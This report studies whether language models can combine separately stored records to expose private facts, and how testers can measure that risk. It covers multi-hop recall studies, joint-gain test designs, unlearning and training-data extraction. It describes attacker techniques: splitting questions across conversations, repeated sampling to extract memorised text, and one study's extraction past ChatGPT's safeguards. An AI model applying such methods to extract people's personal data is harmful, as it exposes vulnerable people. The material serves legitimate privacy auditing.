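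Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question greatly improved Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-fact questions, which was 46% without them. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they seem to let the model do more computation before it replies. Google does not let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt marked every response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some responses used hidden reasoning.

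Facts in the prompt should be easier to join, since the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights, but small models can still fail. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters and gave them three people's birth years, along with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models then had to give Bob's birth year straight away. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years. Most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens (a few hundred words) of unrelated text.

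The table compares how models did on questions that required two facts when they answered without writing out their reasoning. The questions differ in difficulty, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model and study | Facts to be joined | Location | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, Karmim and colleagues | Invented people, never in joined sentences | Weights | 1–2% |
| GPT-2 type, Karmim and colleagues | Invented people, already in joined sentences | Weights | Up to 76% |
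| Llama 3 8B, Balesni and colleagues | One invented fact, one public fact | Weights | About 20% |
| GPT-4, Greenblatt | Public facts | Weights | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4, Greenblatt | Public facts | Weights | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt | Public facts | Weights | 60% |
| 8B models, Allen-Zhu | Birth years | Prompt | About 50% at best |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Greenblatt | Tables of public facts | Prompt | 100%, with the problem repeated |

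OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, can join longer chains of facts. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 questions and asked Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each question at least 20 times. OpenAI's system recorded no reasoning tokens for either model. To answer one question, the models had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol never was. Adding two more steps, so that the question started from Albert Einstein's birthplace, reduced Astra's accuracy to 20%.

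Subramani estimates from an informal test with few questions that Astra can manage four or five steps if some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani assumes that Astra has a looped design and thinks looping may explain the improvement, but Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* treats Astra's architecture as rumour.

Small models' failures on invented people don't show that a large model will fail on Marta's records, but it isn't safe to assume that it will succeed either. Web text repeats the atomic numbers of elements and the names of airports many times, while Marta's address may appear in a single record, and Greenblatt and Subramani did not test facts that appear so rarely. Even the invented facts had more repetition than most real records, since Balesni and colleagues reworded each one 30 times and Karmim and colleagues wrote five versions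 of each biography.

### Many weak clues

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on combining hints in *Connecting the Dots*. They tested whether a model could work out a dangerous fact after its developer had removed every explicit statement of it from the training data. In their best-known test, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and a place called "City 50337". One document might list City 50337 as 16,900 km from Sydney.

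One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance normally identifies the right one. Together the documents show that City 50337 is Paris, though no single document does. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not identify the city from one nearby neighbour. They also added small errors to the distances, so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

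They then asked the model new questions with no distances in the prompt, so it had to rely on information stored in its weights. Across five hidden cities, it named the right city 56% of the time. When it had to choose between a typical local dish and dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the local dish an average probability of 57%. The training documents had not mentioned food, so the model had to combine the city it had inferred with what it already knew about the country.

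In the other four tasks, the models had to work out:

- how often a coin lands on heads, from individual flips
- what a mathematical function does, from examples of its inputs and outputs
- which two functions produced a mixed set of examples, without any names for the functions
- the values of hidden variables that are each 0 or 1, from whether sums of them were odd or even

GPT-3.5 did better than the baselines on all five tasks. GPT-4 did better still on the four tasks the researchers gave it; they left out the one with named functions because of the cost. Both models are now several generations old, and GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 suggests that newer models would do better again.

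The results were unreliable. GPT-3.5 could define simple functions such as adding 14, but did poorly on some that both multiplied and added. Its answers about mixed functions were mostly wrong, though better than guessing. The models were also poor at saying whether a coin landed on heads 70% or 80% of the time. But models trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers could use this difference to tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had been trained on. A model can therefore infer something that its direct answers do not show, and a tester may need to compare it with a reference model to find this out.

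With the documents in its prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on three. The researchers gave it up to 200 documents at once and did not let it reason in writing. Pairs of facts, however, had been easier to join when they were in the prompt. A test that pastes records into the prompt could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a model can infer from its weights.

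For a single tenant, the main limit is the number of clues. Each hidden city had about 5,000 training documents, and telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, but Marta's file might have only a few relevant notes. The refuge may be at greater risk, because every tenant who has lived there could have left hints about it in the files. If the model inferred what the building was, anyone who knew Marta's address could ask the model about it.

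Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, later reversed the direction of the inference. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, with no examples of the chatbots' replies. One of them, Pangolin, always replied in German, another gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and the third, Axolotl, used words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put sample replies in the prompt and asked the model its name, which tested whether it could match the behaviour in the prompt to a description it had learned in training.

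GPT-4o often identified itself as Pangolin after seeing replies in German, but the models mostly failed to name the other two chatbots. GPT-4o became less likely to give the name Axolotl after seeing replies full of words that began with vowels. An attacker could try something similar by describing a tenant's habits and asking who she is. In a second experiment, GPT-4o learned both the descriptions and the behaviour in training. The team fine-tuned it in stages on replies with more and more words that began with vowels. A version that had already learned Axolotl's description picked up the habit more strongly than one that had not.

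### Why a failed question does not clear a model

Writing the steps down removes the main obstacle to joining two facts, because each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Once the model has written "Flat 3, 14 Mill Lane", it can start again from its first layer with the address as input, and it needs only one more fact. On the same questions about invented people, the models that Balesni and colleagues tested went from chance to high accuracy when they wrote the steps down.

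The difficulty is then mostly recalling each fact. If a model correctly states Marta's address 60% of the time and what the flat is used for 60% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get both right about 36% of the time. A tester who asks only for an immediate answer might see no correct answers and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

An attacker could also join the facts themselves, by asking where Marta lives and then, in a separate conversation, what Flat 3, 14 Mill Lane, is used for. If the model answers both questions, the attacker learns that she lives in a refuge even if the model can't connect the two facts. Latent composition adds to the risk mainly when the operator blocks one of these answers or reads the model's written reasoning to catch leaks. A model that goes straight from Marta's name to "refuge" never writes the address that a filter would look for.

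The housing office should therefore start by testing whether the model can recall each fact separately. It should then ask the question that requires joining them in several ways, with an immediate answer, with filler text after the question, and with the model's reasoning switched on. If users can see the reasoning, the tester needs to check both it and the final answer for leaks. Given Zhang and Chen's results, the office should run these tests on the version it plans to release.

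The direction of the question also matters. Treutlein and colleagues describe earlier research in which models that learned a relationship in one order often could not use it in the other. For example, a model that can give Marta's address might fail when asked who lives at Flat 3, or the reverse. But they found that their own models could work some functions backwards, so a tester should try both directions.

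A model's failure to recall either fact under any of these conditions is better evidence of safety than its failure on the joined question alone. It is still weak evidence that the model can't draw conclusions from many small clues. The model that identified Paris had not seen any document that named the hidden city, so checking the training data for that fact would have found nothing.

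## How can a test isolate facts that only the combination reveals?

To find out whether a model has combined two files, a tester can train several versions of it on different selections of the files and ask each version the same questions. If only the version trained on both files can answer, the answer came from the combination. The method works only if the facts tested require both files, and many facts that seem to require both can be inferred from one.

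### What counts as a combined-source fact

A combined-source fact follows from a set of sources together but not from any one of them. A tester can make "follows from" exact by using the definition in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024). The tester starts with a list of facts and a list of rules, such as "if a person lives at an address, and that address is a refuge, the person lives in a refuge". The tester then applies the rules to the facts, adds the results to the list of facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The finished list, called the deductive closure of the original list and written Ω, contains everything that anyone could deduce from the original facts using those rules.

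Let A and B be two sources, and let K be everything the attacker already knows. A fact f is a combined-source fact of A and B if

f is in Ω(A ∪ B ∪ K), but is in neither Ω(A ∪ K) nor Ω(B ∪ K)

where ∪ means putting the lists together. Marta's refuge meets this definition when A is the housing file and B is the grants list. It no longer does if the grants office has published its list online, because the list then belongs to K and the housing file is enough. The tester therefore has to write down what K contains. For a general-purpose model, that should include anything it could have learned from the public web.

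With three or more sources, the tester should also look for the smallest group that reveals the fact. Marta's refuge can be inferred from the housing file, the grants list and the library's loan records together, and from none of them alone, but the first two are enough.

Checking that neither file proves the fact is not enough, since one file can still make it likely. If nine in ten tenants who moved within a week of applying live in a refuge, the housing file alone makes it very likely that Marta, who moved that quickly, lives in one. The tester must also check that the best guess from each file is hardly better than a guess made without either. They can measure this before anyone trains a model by running an imputer on the housing file alone, then on the grants list alone.

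*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) sets similar conditions for a privacy harm that arises from a chain of events. Each step must be lawful on its own, the harm must depend on every step, and the chain must carry information out of the setting where the person shared it. A test of whether a model can join records does not need to involve harm. A model that can match tenants' addresses to a list of flats with new boilers can probably also match them to a list of refuges, so the tester can ask about boilers without putting anyone's secret in a report.

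### Training a model on each selection of files

Suppose a hospital keeps a visit log with each patient's name and the date, time and room of each appointment. It also has a timetable showing which specialist clinic uses each room at each hour. Neither file gives a diagnosis. But if the log shows a patient in Room 6 at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, and Room 6 is assigned to the epilepsy clinic on Tuesday afternoons in the timetable, the patient probably has epilepsy. Five clinics share the rooms, so the possible answers are asthma, diabetes, epilepsy, hepatitis and HIV.

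The tester trains five models that differ only in their training data and asks each for the diagnoses of the same patients. All the scores are invented.

| Training data | Correct answers | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither file | 20% | How often guessing works |
| Visit log only | 24% | What the log gives away by itself |
| Timetable only | 22% | What the timetable gives away by itself |
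| Both files | 61% | What the two files give away together |
| A plain statement of each diagnosis | 98% | Whether the questions can bring out a fact the model has stored |

With five equally common diagnoses, a model that has seen neither file should be right 20% of the time. If it scored 45%, either the wording of the questions would reveal some of the answers or the model's earlier training data would have included these patients.

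The log adds 4 points, perhaps because people with diabetes come in more often than people with asthma. The timetable adds 2 points, perhaps because clinics that run more sessions are a better guess. If the log alone brought the score to 58%, the log would be the leak, and the hospital could not fix it by withholding the timetable.

If the two files only contributed these separate hints, a model trained on both should score about 20 + 4 + 2 = 26%. It scores 61%. The difference is the joint gain:

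joint gain = both − log only − timetable only + neither = 61 − 24 − 22 + 20 = 35 points

The formula adds back the 20% guessing rate because each single-file score includes it, so subtracting both scores removes it twice. Subtracting only 20% from 61% would give 41 points, but 6 of those come from hints in one file or the other.

The last model is a positive control, which shows that the test can detect a leak. Suppose the model trained on both files had scored only 21%. It might be unable to join the files, but it might also have trained too briefly, misunderstood the questions or refused to discuss anyone's health. A control score of 98% makes the other explanations unlikely. If the control had also scored 21%, the test would have been inconclusive. The control does not prove that the model trained on both files remembers the two facts it has to join, so the tester should also ask that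 model which room a patient visited and which clinic used that room.

Patients can be exposed even when the joint gain is below zero. If both files stated the diagnosis, either one would expose the patients. A model might score 95% with either file alone and 96% with both. Because the files are redundant, the joint gain would be 96 − 95 − 95 + 20 = −74 points.

The formula also assumes that the gains from separate hints can be added, which is only a convention. If each file alone raised accuracy to 40%, adding the gains would predict 60% for both. Multiplying the odds, which treats the files as independent evidence, would predict 64%. The formula could then show a joint gain of 4 points even if the model had never matched a patient to a clinic. In the hospital example the two methods predict 26.0% and 26.3%, so the choice hardly matters. This is another reason to pick facts for which each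 file alone provides little evidence.

The tester could strengthen the result by training one more model on the real log and a false timetable, with the clinics swapped between rooms. If the model's answers matched the false timetable, that would be direct evidence that it was using the timetable to answer. This model would also train on as much hospital text as the one trained on both real files, which rules out the extra text alone as the cause of the improved score.

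### How many people to test

With 300 patients, the joint gain of 35 points has a standard error of about 5 points if the four scores are independent. The true gain probably lies between 25 and 45 points, which is precise enough to show that joining happened. The tester would need far more patients, about 2,300, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points.

Training is partly random, as Jayaraman and Evans saw when retraining exposed some new patients. Testers should therefore train each version several times from different random starting points, or they could mistake a lucky run for a gain from combining the records.

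Many tests end with no successes, and testers can easily read too much into that. If a tester asks for combined-source facts that nobody could guess, such as an exact street address, the model might get none right in 300 independent trials. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is just under 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

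An upper limit of 1% cannot exclude a risk to one person in 10,000. If the model leaked at that rate, 300 trials would reveal no leak 97% of the time, yet in a hospital with 500,000 patients the model would expose 50 people. The tester would need about 30,000 trials without a success to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

The calculation only works if the tester picks patients at random and counts each one once. Asking about each of 30 patients in ten ways gives 300 answers but only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to nearly 10%. The calculation also doesn't work for questions with five possible answers, where guessing alone would produce about 60 successes in 300. Since a random sample will contain few unusual patients, the tester could run a separate test on people more likely to be exposed, such as those whose details recur in many records.

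### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Training a large model five times, with repeats, may cost more than an organisation can afford. The tester could instead plant invented patients in a single training run, much as privacy auditors plant single artificial records, called canaries. For each invented patient, the tester randomly chooses to include the visit record, the matching timetable entry, both, neither, or a plain statement of the diagnosis. Each patient needs a unique room and hour, so that one patient's timetable entry doesn't help the model infer another's diagnosis. The tester can then get all five scores from one model.

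Planted pairs are simpler than real records. A real patient may appear in referrals, letters and bills, any of which could let the model infer the answer another way. Balesni and colleagues found that a model that can't combine facts from separate documents may still combine them when they appear in the same document. A test using pairs planted in separate documents could therefore show no leak even though a model trained on the hospital's linked records does leak facts.

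Smaller models are also cheaper, but they may be too weak to combine any records. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that this ability can appear abruptly in models that learn from two kinds of data, such as images and text. In one task, the model performed at chance on the part that needed both inputs until the training data contained about 2,900 paired examples and the model had seen such pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. When all the paired examples came first, the model learned to combine the inputs but had forgotten how by the end of training. Patient records may have a quite different threshold, or none, but a pilot with a small model and a sample of the data could easily fall short of a threshold that the full model would pass.

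Another option is to fine-tune five copies of an existing model. This is realistic if the hospital will make the released model the same way. A model trained from scratch might store the facts differently and combine them more easily than the fine-tuned copies do. The existing model may also have been trained on one of the files already. If it has seen the timetable on the hospital's website, the copy fine-tuned only on the log effectively has both files, and its high score would make the log look like the source of the leak. The tester can check for this by asking the existing model about the timetable before fine-tuning it.

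*Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) also approximates retraining, by averaging the weights of models trained on separate parts of the data to predict how a model trained on the whole mixture would perform. In one experiment with mixed sources, the merged models' scores correlated at 0.989 with those of models trained on the real mixtures. Those scores measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, where facts that depend on combining records would make up a tiny share. A merged model could match the real one on that measure and still miss all of those facts, because none of the models merged into it had trained on both files.

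### Experiments that come close

No published study appears to have trained the full set of models on records about people. The nearest match in design uses arithmetic. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, trained small models on different selections of data groups to learn how the groups affect each other. With two sources, their general formula becomes

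score = c₀ + c_A·z_A + c_B·z_B + c_AB·z_A·z_B

where each z is 1 if the training data include that source and 0 if they don't. The hospital example fits this with 20 + 4 + 2 + 35 = 61, so the last coefficient is the joint gain.

The formula needs a model for every possible selection of sources, and each added source doubles the number of selections, so three sources need eight models and ten need 1,024. Heidari and colleagues avoided training them all by fitting a predictor to results from a sample of selections. In their main task, each question chained three steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data came in 24 groups, some teaching the same step and some teaching different ones, which makes about 16.8 million possible selections. Fitted to the results for 1,024 of them, one version of their predictor had 89% less error on the rest than a standard method that gives each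 group a fixed contribution. The standard method can't represent joining because its joint gain is always zero.

Most existing tools for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data share this limitation, according to *ProxySPEX* (2025). The paper describes a method that found both redundant and complementary images in an image classifier's training data. A tester who used an ordinary tracing tool on the hospital model could get a score for each file but miss the effect of combining them. Heidari and colleagues' approach avoids this problem, but it still takes hundreds of training runs, and nobody has shown that it works for facts that appear in only one or two records.

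Other researchers have studied facts that only combined sources reveal without training a model on those sources. In *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, Rollings and Oard (2025) wanted to help officials who review secret documents before release, and treated the problem as question answering that requires several passages. For each of 4,000 questions, they took ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two of which together contained the answer. One of those two represented a document awaiting review, and the other nine represented what the public already knew. They removed one sentence at a time from the document under review and checked whether a model could still answer the question.

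A question counts as exposed if the model can answer it with all the text in place, and as reducibly exposed if removing a single sentence then makes the answer wrong. The best system, Beam Retriever, answered 2,722 questions correctly, but only 639 of them were reducibly exposed. With its most successful prompt, GPT-4o answered 2,370 correctly, and 990 of those were reducibly exposed.

Rollings and Oard give three possible reasons why an answer survives. The model may know it from training, the other nine paragraphs may be enough, or several sentences in the reviewed paragraph may each be enough. In the first two cases, the answer doesn't depend on the combination, and the tester uses the "neither" and single-source models to find such cases. Counting every correct answer as a mosaic leak would have greatly overstated the risk.

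Protection against one model also worked poorly against another. Removing the sentences that mattered to GPT-4o achieved only 45% of the reduction possible for Beam Retriever. When asked directly which sentence to remove, GPT-4o named one that worked in only 54% of the cases where one existed.

The researchers' second experiment used a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which films an actor appeared in and which awards the films won. They hid 150 facts as secrets and set aside a third of the rest for review. Three prediction programs then ranked each secret among 100 mostly absurd alternatives. If a program ranks "Jack Lemmon won a best actor award" above all the alternatives, the secret is fully exposed.

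Only 48 of the 150 secrets were useful for measuring the effect of withholding one fact. All the programs could infer 21 from public facts alone, and none could infer 46 even with everything available. For another 35, removing any single fact was not enough to prevent the inference. A tester choosing facts for the hospital should expect to lose a similar share and start with a long list. Running an experiment like this on the files themselves would shorten that list with little effort before training anything.

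Other experiments split the information among several AI agents. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios in which each agent holds a harmless table and an attacker questions them in turn. In one, the attacker matches customer numbers to names, purchases and insurance claims, and learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. When the agents' only defence was basic reasoning, the attacker succeeded in over 60% of the sensitive cases. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) uses 1,001 questions to test what an observer could infer from a research agent's web searches.

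Both studies measure what systems reveal while in use, so they don't show whether a model can combine facts stored in its weights. But Patil and colleagues also recorded whether the attacker obtained every intermediate fact correctly, which separates failing to retrieve the facts from failing to reason from them.

### Deleting a source after training

Instead of training another model without the timetable, a tester could train one model on both files and then try to make it forget the timetable. Researchers call this machine unlearning. A common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, which makes the model less likely to predict its words. Unlearning research includes the most detailed experiments on whether a model can still infer a forgotten fact from the facts that support it.

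Wu and colleagues defined deep unlearning as removing enough that nobody can deduce the target fact from what remains. In the notation above, a target k is deeply unlearned if k is not in Ω(K − U), where K is now everything the model knew and U is everything it has forgotten. In their example, the target is the fact that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. A model that forgets this fact may still know that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, and the target follows from those two facts under the family rules in their dataset.

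For the experiment, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules such as the one linking a husband to a child. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B, and tried four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time. They scored each attempt in two ways:

- **Recall** is the share of facts the model forgot out of a smallest set whose removal would block every deduction. Several such sets may exist, and they used the one that gave the highest score.
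- **Accuracy** is the share of all the other facts that the model still knew.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, with a recall of 0.75 when accuracy was at least 0.8. The same method could remove the target sentence alone with little damage. Blocking the deductions was much harder because it could require removing more than ten facts, and the model tended to lose other family facts in the process.

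These scores describe what an attacker could deduce after asking the model for each fact separately. Wu and colleagues applied the rules themselves and did not test whether the models could join the facts. The scores therefore do not measure the joint gain, and a model could do badly on them even if it could not join any facts.

Deletion is also a poor substitute for leaving a file out of training. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, removed single links from chains of public facts, such as who runs Tesla, and then asked questions that depended on them, such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, they could still extract 90.0% of the answers to the chained questions, down from 98.1%. They could also still extract 66.8% of the removed links themselves, so the small drop doesn't show that the links hardly mattered. For facts this well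 known, the model may also have learned a direct association between the company and the birthplace.

Facts that a model seems to have forgotten can come back. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget facts, then stored its weights with fewer digits, a common way to save memory. This restored 85.7% of the single facts that the model had appeared to forget, and 88.5% of the answers that needed several facts. Results for other methods and models ranged from almost no recovery to nearly 90%. If the hospital's tester used an unlearned model in place of the one trained only on the visit log, that model might still contain the timetable. Its score would then be too high, and the joint gain would be too low.

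Most earlier tests used questions that followed a chain, such as from a person to a country to a continent. Qian and colleagues also tested five other forms of logic, including elimination, where the model must rule out the alternatives, and reasoning backwards from a false consequence. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 63.5% of its original level on chain questions but by only 27.6% on backwards questions. Some methods raised accuracy on certain forms. The benchmark covers public facts and the Harry Potter books, and the researchers say it does not extend to private information that a model has memorised. Still, a tester who asks only "What is this patient's diagnosis?" should also ask which of the five clinics the patient has no reason to attend.

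A model can also fail a joined question because unlearning has damaged it generally. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) separates this damage from real forgetting by also testing facts more than three links away from the deleted one. On Llama 3 8B, one widely used method scored 0.635 for forgetting the target facts but only 0.406 on questions that reached them through other facts, and it did little damage elsewhere. Another method scored 0.950 on those indirect questions but left the model able to answer only 27% of the unrelated ones. The hospital's tester needs a similar check, because a model that has lost its general ability will look safe on every privacy question.

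Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for the supporting facts inside larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Their program starts from one end of a target fact, asks the model for related people and things, and follows the links until it reaches the other end. It also picks up names that appear in the model's internal activity but not in its answers. On Gemma, the answers alone led to a valid route for 76% of the 100 targets, and adding the internal readings raised this to 93%. A tester who lists combinations by hand, or finds them only by questioning the model, is likely to miss some.

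The researchers then compared three amounts of deletion. They scored each from 0 (every route to the target was as strong as before) to 1 (every route was broken). They also checked how often the model still gave the same answers about nearby facts. These are the results for Gemma with one of the five unlearning methods they tried.

| What Wang and colleagues deleted | Routes broken (0 to 1) | Nearby answers unchanged |
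|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.387 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 20% |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.583 | 84% |

A minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight containing at least one from every route the program found. Deleting only those facts preserved far more than deleting everything, but left many routes partly usable. The five methods differed widely, and on Qwen the minimum cut scored between 0.88 and 0.94.

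Organisations can apply the same idea before training, when leaving a fact out is certain to work. To prevent the join, the hospital could remove only the room numbers from the visit log instead of withholding both files, provided that the appointment times alone don't identify the clinic. The model could still learn from everything else in the log.

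## How is memorised training data extracted and measured?

A model can join two records only if it has memorised something from each. Extraction tests measure memorisation by checking whether the model will output passages from its training data. AI developers often publish the results when they release a model.

### The basic test

A tester splits a passage from a training record in two, prompts the model with the first part (the prefix), and compares the model's continuation with the second part (the suffix). Each part is usually 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long. In a note about Marta, the prefix might end with "Ms Lind has moved, so please send letters to", and the suffix would begin with "Flat 3, 14 Mill Lane".

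In the strict version of the test, the model takes the most probable token at every step, a method called greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 tokens match.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, takes little compute and normally gives the same result every time. But many services choose each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones, so a user who repeats a prompt gets different answers. Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that the model has memorised almost perfectly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B. The model's most probable token was correct for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding went wrong there and did not return to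 the correct text. When each token was instead drawn at random from the 40 most probable, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

### Counting repeated attempts

The probabilistic test uses that chance, q, in place of a yes or no. The tester can compute q without generating any text, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the true suffix. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

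1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of extracting the passage (q = 0.01), an attacker who makes 300 attempts (n = 300) has about a 95% chance of getting it at least once. For the Pythia passage, 17 attempts would be enough to reach the same probability.

The tester has to decide how many attempts to allow and what chance of success is too high. An attacker who can check a phone number by ringing it needs only one success, so even a 10% chance may be too high for personal data.

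Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 passages from its training data, taken from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The strict test extracted 1.3% of them, and the probabilistic test extracted up to 9.04% with enough attempts. If a passage counts only when the attacker has at least an even chance of extracting it, the probabilistic rate stays below 1.3% until the attacker makes about 17 attempts per passage. The strict test can therefore overstate the risk when an operator tightly limits queries. The two tests can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under the strict test but less under the probabilistic one.

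With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check this, the researchers tested 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. They counted a passage if the attacker had at least a 90% chance of getting it within 500,000 attempts. This was true of 0.3% of the unseen emails and 4.4% of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a collection made for spam research, so they may also have been harder to predict.

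### Allowing for small differences

Exact matching misses a passage if the model's output differs from the training text by even one comma. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted outputs within five token edits of the true suffix. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. In the probabilistic test, a passage counted as extracted if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it.

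| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic | 1.42% | 2.57% |

On Wikipedia articles written after the model's training data ended, the rates stayed close to zero.

Near matches are hard to count because, with 32,000 possible tokens, there are over a trillion ways to change just two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Cooper and colleagues' program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to count as near matches. It may discard some near matches, so the true rates could be higher.

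Most of the differences that near matching allows are trivial. Llama 2 70B could produce 1,289 passages of *The Great Gatsby* only in a slightly altered form, often with different spacing around a dash. In a housing file, a small difference can matter much more. An output with "Flat 8" in place of "Flat 3" would count as a near match despite giving the wrong address, while a paraphrase with the right address would not. A privacy tester should therefore check whether the output contains the sensitive fact, such as the address or diagnosis, as well as how closely the wording matches.

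### Planted secrets and exposure

A model may have memorised a secret too weakly to output it. Carlini and colleagues devised a score called exposure for this situation in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). The tester chooses a secret at random, such as a four-digit door code, and plants a sentence containing it in the training data. After training, the tester puts each of the 10,000 possible codes into the sentence and ranks them by the probability the model gives them. The score is

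exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

The planted code's exposure is 13.3 if it ranks first, 10.0 if it ranks tenth, and 1.0 if it ranks 5,000th. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. Greedy decoding would not produce a code ranked tenth, but an attacker could easily try ten codes at the door.

The code is random, so a model cannot infer it from patterns among other tenants. Without memorisation, only about one in 1,000 such secrets would reach an exposure of 10.

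However, the score requires a large number of possible secrets. With the five diagnoses in the hospital example, the highest possible exposure is 2.3, and a model would reach it by luck one time in five. A tester who plants pairs of records to see whether a model joins them would do better to make the answer a random code.

### Comparing models trained with and without a record

Real records are not random, so the tester needs another way to allow for what a model could guess. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed one in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2023):

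counterfactual memorisation = average loss on a record for models trained without it − average loss for models trained with it

Suppose the average loss on the note about Marta is 2.0 for models that never saw it and 0.5 for models that did. Its score is the difference, 1.5. A standard sentence about office hours might have a loss of 0.3 without the record and 0.2 with it, so its score is 0.1. An extraction test could count both as extracted, though only the first depends much on Marta's file.

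This is the same comparison used for training-attributable leakage, but with the loss instead of an attacker's success rate, and it also requires many models. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a small language model, each on a random half of 1,500 records, so every record was missing from about 500 of the models.

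### What extraction tests have found

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) traces the current methods to a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, then used membership inference to pick out passages that probably came from its training data. Some of these passages contained sensitive information. Carlini and colleagues later found that models memorise more as they get larger and as passages are repeated more often in the training data, and that longer prompts extract more of the memorised text. Nasr and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of training text from several models and showed that ChatGPT's safeguards did not fully prevent extraction.

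Lukas and colleagues (2023) distinguished three ways an attacker might get personal data from a model: extracting anyone's details, filling in a detail missing from a known sentence, or choosing the right detail from a list of candidates. The last two more closely resemble an attack by someone who already holds part of Marta's file.

In more recent results, a language model reproduced passages far more often when they were repeated in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested a model called Comma on passages from its training data. The model produced the true next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts for passages that had appeared once and 48.5% for those that had appeared at least ten times, though the second group had only 26 passages.

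Fine-tuned models can leak details that appear only once in their fine-tuning data. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails and prompted them with the text before a phone number. Llama 3.2 1B completed 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B 44.8%. For numbers that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, which probably explains some of the difference from Comma. The Enron emails are also in public training datasets, so the models may have seen some of the numbers before fine-tuning. Even so, these results are more relevant than Comma's to a housing office that fine-tunes a model on its case notes.

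Developers' own tests look more reassuring. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google tested over 700,000 training documents, and an automated detector found no personal information in the outputs that counted as memorised. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports the same result for a family of Google's open models. *VaultGemma* (2025) found no memorised passages in about a million tests of a model trained with differential privacy.

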